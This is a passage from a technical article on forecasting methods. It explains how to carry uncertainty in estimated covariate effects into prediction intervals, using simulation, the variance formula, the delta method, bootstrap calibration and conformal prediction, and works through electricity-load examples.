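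Simulated intervals can also omit uncertainty in the estimated parameters. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* (2017) describes an R function that forecasts with a neural network and builds its intervals from 1,000 simulated future paths. All the paths come from the same fitted model, so they differ only in their random errors. The function doesn't compute these intervals by default because the simulation is a little slow.

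Prophet, a forecasting program that Facebook released in 2017, simulates uncertainty about the trend by default, according to Facebook's *Prophet forecasting at scale* (2017). Its documentation distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: future changes in the trend, the estimated seasonal pattern and the noise. The default intervals include uncertainty from the trend and the noise. Including uncertainty from the seasonal pattern requires full Bayesian sampling, which takes several minutes instead of seconds.

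Covariates, which Prophet calls extra regressors, work the same way. The R manual page for Prophet describes a table of their coefficients with lower and upper bounds, but the bounds differ from the estimate only if full sampling is on. A Packt handbook also recommends full sampling for readers who need uncertainty for holidays or extra regressors. LinkedIn's *Uncertainty Intervals* gives the default for *uncertainty_samples* as 1,000 and the default for *mcmc_samples*, which controls full sampling, as 0. With these defaults, all 1,000 samples use the same value of the temperature effect, although the setting names could easily lead a user to assume that it varies.

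Prophet 1.4.0, released in August 2026, added support for nested models for extra regressors. A nested model that forecasts temperature may help with uncertainty about future temperatures, but uncertainty about their effect is separate.

Stata's *forecast solve* command can do the whole calculation. Its *betas* option draws new coefficients for every run from a normal distribution with the estimated covariance matrix, and its *errors* option adds noise. In one example, the manual uses *betas* alone and labels the result a 95% prediction interval, although it leaves out the noise. Adding the noise in the next example makes the interval much wider.

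When a two-stage forecaster enters a coefficient from another study into this command, Stata treats the equation as exact unless the forecaster also supplies the coefficient's variance through one option and the noise variance through another. Stata also assumes that coefficients from separately estimated equations have uncorrelated errors, which may be wrong if the equations share data.

### The algorithm

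A forecaster who has β̂ and V can propagate the effect uncertainty in five steps:

1. Draw a complete set of effects from a normal distribution with mean β̂ and covariance matrix V, or pick a random row from the upstream team's file of draws.
2. Use that set of effects to calculate the expected outcome for every date and place in the forecast.
3. Add noise, with a new value for each date and place, and with any autocorrelation that the noise has.
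4. Record the quantity to forecast, such as the month's total load.
5. Repeat many times, pool the results and read off the percentiles.

If the covariates are uncertain, the forecaster also draws a set of future values for them in each run.

The first step has to draw all the effects together. With two covariates, the forecaster can take two independent standard normal values, z₁ and z₂, and calculate

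β₁ = β̂₁ + s₁z₁

β₂ = β̂₂ + s₂(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. With more covariates, software does the same thing using a matrix L for which LL′ = V, and sets β = β̂ + Lz. On the hot, humid day described earlier, joint draws give the correct combined error of 18 MW. Separate draws would give 40 MW, and r would appear to be 0.04 instead of 0.008.

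A normal distribution can produce impossible values, such as a negative standard deviation. Certara's drug-modelling software draws the effects and the noise standard deviations together, once per simulated replicate, according to the company's *Simulation with parameter uncertainty included*. If a value falls outside its permitted range, the software draws again, and it stops with an error after 1,000 failures.

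However, redrawing values that fall outside an effect's possible range changes the distribution. If an effect can't be negative and its estimate is one standard error above zero, redrawing the negative values raises the average effect by 29%. Setting them to zero, as Snyder, Ord and Koehler did with smoothing constants, raises it by 8%. If many draws fall outside the range, the normal approximation is poor, and the forecaster should ask the upstream team for posterior draws.

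It also helps to save every simulated outcome instead of a summary for each day. A monthly interval depends on how errors on different days vary together, which can't be worked out from daily standard deviations alone. By default, Stata keeps only summaries such as the mean and standard deviation for each period, but its *saving* option stores the simulated values. Storing 1,000 runs for 20 districts over 30 days means keeping 600,000 numbers, which takes about 5 megabytes.

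### One outcome per draw

Some analysts simulate in two nested loops. The outer loop draws the effects, and the inner loop simulates several outcomes from each draw. This multiplies the number of runs, and a forecaster who only wants the pooled distribution needs just one outcome per draw.

With K draws of the effects and J outcomes from each, the simulated mean has variance

(σ² / KJ) × (1 + Jr)

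For a fixed total number of outcomes, KJ, this is lowest when J is 1. Outcomes that share a draw also share its error, so a second outcome from the same draw adds less information than one from a new draw.

Muñoz (2023), in *Estimation of Expectations and Variance Components in Two-Level Nested Simulation Experiments*, tested this with a model of demand for an item that customers buy irregularly. The arrival rate and the order sizes were uncertain because the data covered only 20 past customers. The model's formulas imply an r of 0.49 for demand over 5 periods and 1.47 over 15. With totals of 240, 2,400 and 24,000 simulated outcomes, one outcome per draw gave the most accurate forecast mean each time. For the 15-period forecast, using five outcomes per draw multiplies the variance of the simulated mean by 3.4. (Muñoz's general formula appears to swap the two variances, and two printed variances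 look like misprints, but neither affects the conclusion.)

The advice assumes that drawing the effects takes little time compared with simulating an outcome. If it takes longer, reusing each draw can be efficient. The best number of outcomes per draw is then roughly √(c/r), where c is the time to draw the effects once divided by the time to simulate one outcome. If a draw takes 100 times as long as an outcome and r is 0.25, the best number is about 20.

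An analyst needs at least two outcomes per draw to estimate from the outcomes alone how much variance comes from noise and how much from the effects. This is unnecessary if the forecasting model gives the expected outcome directly. In the load model, for example, the effects' contribution is the variance of a + x∗′β across the draws.

A company that already forecasts by simulation needs no extra runs to propagate the uncertainty in an estimated effect. Suppose it simulates 1,000 months of weather and noise and multiplies every temperature by an estimated effect of 50. To include the uncertainty, it replaces the 50 with a newly drawn value of the effect for each of the 1,000 simulated months.

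### Where the cost lies

Generating 1,000 draws for a linear forecast takes a fraction of a second, but obtaining V can take much longer, and many published studies give only standard errors. With only standard errors, the forecaster can still calculate an upper limit for the combined error by multiplying each one by the absolute value of its covariate and adding the results. In the heat and humidity example, each effect contributes an error of 28 MW, so the limit is 56 MW and r can't exceed 0.08, whatever the correlation. If plug-in coverage of 94% is good enough, the forecaster doesn't need to ask for V.

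Refitting the second model for every upstream draw takes more computing time. Villejo and colleagues timed several methods on one simulated data set for each of three models. For resampling, they fitted the second model 30 times, using several processors at once. The Q method fits it once, with an added term for upstream error. Its low-rank versions define this term on a coarser grid of 1,228 or 365 points instead of 2,672. The table gives times in seconds.

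| Method | Normal outcomes | Counts, simpler model | Counts, more nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Resampling, 30 fits | 36.1 | 44.1 | 95.2 |
| Full Q | 9.8 | 14.3 | 110.8 |
| Low-rank Q, 1,228 points | 14.0 | 25.2 | 76.4 |
| Low-rank Q, 365 points | 5.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 |

The full Q method is three to four times as fast as resampling in the first two models but slower in the third, where the extra term makes an already difficult fit harder. A somewhat coarser grid doesn't always save time, because it adds matrix calculations. The coarsest grid is fast in every case, but in the count models the low-rank versions were slightly miscalibrated.

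Each of these methods takes less than two minutes for a single analysis, but repeated analyses take much longer. At the same speed, 1,000 fits of the first model would take 20 minutes, and applying resampling to 1,000 simulated data sets, as in the calibration test, would take about 10 hours. Villejo and colleagues suggest that analysts for whom such a test would take too long run several propagation methods on their own model and compare the resulting uncertainties. Speed also doesn't matter if the method is wrong for the problem. Resampling, for example, can shrink the second model's coefficient when upstream errors are independent.

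Thirty fits can be enough because each one produces a complete posterior distribution, and only the variance between fits has much simulation error, about 26%. In the dengue application, resampling raised the standard deviation of the humidity coefficient by about 10%, so variance between fits made up about a sixth of the total variance. An error of 26% in that part changes the total standard deviation by only about 2%.

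A slow forecasting model is the remaining obstacle. According to the documentation of Vangja, a package related to Prophet, every posterior draw requires a complete pass through the model. If one pass takes an hour, 1,000 passes take about 42 days. A forecaster who already planned to run the model 1,000 times with different weather can vary the effects in those runs and needs no extra ones. But if the plan was to run the model once and add noise afterwards, varying the effects would take 999 more runs, and a substitute may then be better.

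### How many draws

Percentiles from a simulation have an error of their own. With N independent outcomes, the standard error of the simulated percentile at probability p is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/N) / f

where f is the height of the forecast density at that percentile. For a normal forecast and 1,000 outcomes, the upper end of a 95% interval has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations. Allowing for an r of 0.1 moves that end from 1.96σ to 2.06σ, a correction of 0.096σ, so the simulation error is nearly as large as the correction.

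In the load example, the correction is 4 MW and the simulation error is 17 MW, so a forecaster who runs 1,000 simulations has a 41% chance of getting an upper limit below the exact plug-in limit. Comparing the simulated and plug-in intervals would be a poor way to find out whether the uncertainty in β̂ matters.

However, the simulation error does less harm than this comparison suggests. It varies between simulations, making some intervals too wide and others too narrow. With 1,000 outcomes, the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval varies by about 0.7 percentage points either way, but its average stays close to 95%. The plug-in interval at r = 0.1 is always too narrow, and its coverage averages 93.8%. More draws would reduce the simulation error but not the plug-in shortfall.

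Stata uses only 50 replications by default. The intervals in its manual are based on the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts, which is more precise than using percentiles if the distribution is normal. But the standard deviation from 50 replications still has an error of about 10%, about twice the 5% correction for an r of 0.1.

When the outcome has a known distribution for any given β, the forecaster can avoid most of the simulation error by averaging whole distributions. Instead of adding one random noise value to each draw, the forecaster calculates the full normal distribution around a + x∗′β and averages these distributions over the draws:

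F(y) = (1/K) Σ Φ((y − a − x∗′β_k) / σ)

Here β_k is the kth draw and F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than y. The calculation treats the noise exactly, so simulation error comes only from the draws of β. The table compares the two approaches for the upper end of a 95% interval when r is 0.1. The errors are in units of σ, and the correction is 0.096σ.

| Draws of β | Error with one outcome per draw | Error with averaged distributions |
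|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

At this value of r, 15 averaged distributions are as precise as 1,000 single outcomes. The advantage is smaller when more of the variance comes from the effect. At r = 1, it takes about 160 averaged distributions to match 1,000 outcomes.

Siegert and colleagues averaged distributions in this way, which helps explain why 50 bootstrap re-fits were enough for their daily temperature forecasts. Using more improved the scores very little and took much more computing time. With 8,879 forecasts, 50 re-fits each already required about 444,000 fits for every length of training window. Scores are also less sensitive than tail limits to small changes in a forecast, so 50 may not be enough for a forecaster who needs a 99.9% limit.

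Simulating single outcomes is very inefficient for estimating a 99.9% limit, because only about one outcome in 1,000 lies beyond it. On a day 16 degrees above the reference temperature, the load forecast has an r of 0.08, and the correction to the limit is 24 MW. The simulation error is roughly 60 MW with 1,000 single outcomes and about 2 MW with 1,000 averaged distributions.

### Substitutes for simulation

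| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adding x∗′Vx∗ to the variance | V and a linear model | Any nonlinearity |
| Delta method | V and the forecast's derivatives | Curvature in the forecast |
| Bootstrap calibration | A way to re-simulate the upstream estimate | Errors in the assumed model |
| Held-out errors, including conformal prediction | Many past forecasts made in similar conditions | Conditions unlike those in the record |

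For a linear model with normal errors and known σ, the variance formula is exact and is better than simulation because it has no simulation error. The formula, the delta method and Monte Carlo propagation all give intervals that are too narrow if the upstream team has understated V.

The delta method extends the formula to nonlinear forecasts. It replaces x∗ with the derivatives of the expected outcome with respect to each effect, evaluated at β̂. If the model has no formula for these derivatives, the forecaster can approximate them by running the model once at β̂ and once for each effect, with only that effect changed slightly. A model with eight effects needs nine runs, so this method suits slow simulators.

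The delta method works well only if the forecast is nearly a straight line over the plausible range of effects. Suppose the company expects 1,000 network faults and the log fault rate has a standard error of 0.1. The delta method gives a 95% interval of 804 to 1,196 for the expected number, and calculating the interval on the log scale gives 822 to 1,217. With a standard error of 0.5, the delta method gives 20 to 1,980, compared with 375 to 2,664 on the log scale. In this case, the forecaster can solve the problem by applying the method to the log rate and converting the ends of the interval afterwards. The method fails at a peak or trough of the forecast, where the derivative is zero and the calculated uncertainty is therefore also zero.

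A forecast for a single date often needs neither random draws nor a straight-line approximation. Many nonlinear models, including the fault model, use the covariates only through the sum x∗′β, which is normal with mean x∗′β̂ and variance x∗′Vx∗, however many covariates there are. The forecaster can calculate the forecast distribution at a few dozen evenly spaced percentiles of this sum and average the results. This method is inconvenient for totals over several dates, because they depend on a different sum for each date.

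Bootstrap calibration keeps the plug-in forecast but changes which percentile the forecaster reads from it. Tian and colleagues describe the general procedure. Adapted to the load forecast, it works as follows:

1. Simulate a new upstream estimate, β\*, as if β̂ were the true effect. Normally this means generating artificial upstream data and re-fitting the model, but with V the forecaster can draw β\* directly.
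2. Simulate a load, again treating β̂ as true.
3. Calculate the probability that a plug-in forecast based on β\* gives to loads at or below the simulated one.
4. Repeat many times and find the 97.5th percentile of these probabilities.

If r is 0.25, the answer is 0.986. The forecaster then uses the 98.6th percentile of the real plug-in forecast as the 97.5% limit. In this model, this gives exactly the proper limit, 1.96σ√(1 + r). Tian and colleagues also describe an algebraic correction that needs no simulation, but the necessary formula is not known for most models.

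A bootstrap can also produce a complete forecast distribution. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz did this for seasonal ARIMA models, with and without allowing for estimation error. In their simulations, average coverage was closer to the nominal level when the distributions included estimation error, which mattered most in small samples and when the noise wasn't normal. Muñoz prefers posterior draws, partly because the theory behind the delta method and resampling requires a large sample of real data, and with that much data parameter uncertainty may not matter much.

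### Learning from past errors

A forecaster with a long record can measure the errors of past forecasts instead of using V. The errors must come from outcomes that the models weren't fitted to. With 56 observations and five coefficients, for example, the average squared error is about 0.91σ² on the fitting data and about 1.09σ² on new data from the same range of conditions. Nominal 95% intervals based on the fitting errors would cover about 93% of new outcomes.

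Conformal prediction turns held-out errors into an interval with a coverage guarantee. With 99 held-out forecasts, the forecaster sorts the absolute errors and extends the interval by the 95th smallest on each side of the new forecast. The interval has at least 95% coverage if the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable. This holds even if the model is wrong, and for any noise distribution.

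This approach can have an advantage over propagating V, which describes only how large the error in β̂ is likely to be. If the company uses the same β̂ throughout the record and in the new forecast, the held-out errors reflect the actual error in β̂, and the company can use them to re-centre its forecasts.

But the held-out errors have to come from cases similar to the one being forecast. Suppose the upstream standard error is 12.5 MW per degree and the held-out days are all 3 degrees above the reference temperature. The error in β̂ contributes about 38 MW on those days but 150 MW on a day 12 degrees above the reference. An interval based on the held-out errors would have about 89% coverage on that hotter day. For an untried policy, where r tends to be largest, there may be no relevant errors to use.

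Grouping the errors by conditions helps if every group is large enough. In an example from LinkedIn, the interval width depends on the hour of the week, with a separate rule for groups with too few observations. Temperature would be a natural way to group errors for load, but the hottest group would be the smallest. Conformal intervals need at least 19 held-out cases for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%, and for monthly totals each case is a whole month.

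Held-out errors already include the error in β̂, so a forecaster who sets the noise variance from them shouldn't simply add x∗′Vx∗. If the held-out days are as hot as the forecast day, at 12 degrees, their error variance averages 62,500. That includes 22,500 from the error in β̂, and adding it again would make the interval 17% too wide. As with a re-fitted second model, the forecaster should subtract the average value of x′Vx over the held-out days, then add its value for the forecast day.

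### A screening procedure

To choose a method, the forecaster can start by calculating r, which takes a few minutes if V is available. The forecaster should calculate r for the quantity the decision depends on, at the planned or expected covariate values. For a monthly fuel purchase, that quantity is the monthly total. The denominator should include everything the plug-in forecast already allows for, such as autocorrelated noise and uncertain weather.

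The forecaster can also calculate how wrong V would have to be to change the answer. For a single day at 8 degrees, r reaches 0.05 if the standard error is 5.6 MW per degree, 1.6 times the reported 3.5. Ignoring a strong correlation between districts could easily cause an error of that size, so the forecaster should ask how the upstream team calculated V before dismissing it.

Next comes a check for nonlinearity. The forecaster calculates the expected outcome at β̂ and at two other sets of effects:

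β̂ ± 1.96 Vx∗ / √(x∗′Vx∗)

Moving x∗′β to the two ends of its 95% confidence interval shows whether the variance formula is suitable. For load at 8 degrees, the expected changes from the reference load are 345, 400 and 455 MW. These are evenly spaced, so the formula is suitable. For 1,000 expected faults and a standard error of 0.1 on the log rate, the results are 822, 1,000 and 1,217. The spacing is slightly uneven, and with a standard error of 0.5 it would be very uneven.

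The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. For a 95% interval, an r below 0.05 lowers coverage by at most about half a percentage point, which few forecasters would notice. For a 99.9% limit, an r of 0.05 leads to 28% more exceedances than stated, so 0.02 is a safer cut-off. Above the cut-off, the variance formula is enough for a linear forecast with roughly normal errors. Simulation is better if the forecast is clearly nonlinear, if a total combines several nonlinear forecasts, or if the forecaster is simulating anyway.

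The table applies these rules to the electricity company. The standard error is 3.5 MW per degree, and daily noise is independent.

| Forecast | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for one day at 8 degrees | 0.02 | Plug-in |
| 99.9% limit for one day at 16 degrees | 0.08 | Variance formula |
| 95% interval for a 30-day total at 8 degrees | 0.59 | Variance formula |
| The same total, with simulated temperatures that vary independently by 3 degrees a day | 0.38 | Simulation, with no extra runs |
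| 95% interval for a count of 1,000 faults, with extra variation (k = 50) | 0.5 | Simulation or averaged distributions |

For the day at 16 degrees, the formula raises the 99.9% limit from 618 to 642 MW above the expected load. Demand would exceed the 618 MW limit about 1.5 times as often as stated. For the 30-day total, the formula raises the standard deviation from 1,095 to 1,380 MW-days and coverage from 88% to 95%.

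In a linear model, a forecaster who knows r saves almost no work by choosing the plug-in forecast, because the correction only requires multiplying the interval's width by √(1 + r). The screening saves more work when V is unavailable and an upper limit on r is already small, or when propagation would require hundreds of extra fits or slow model runs.
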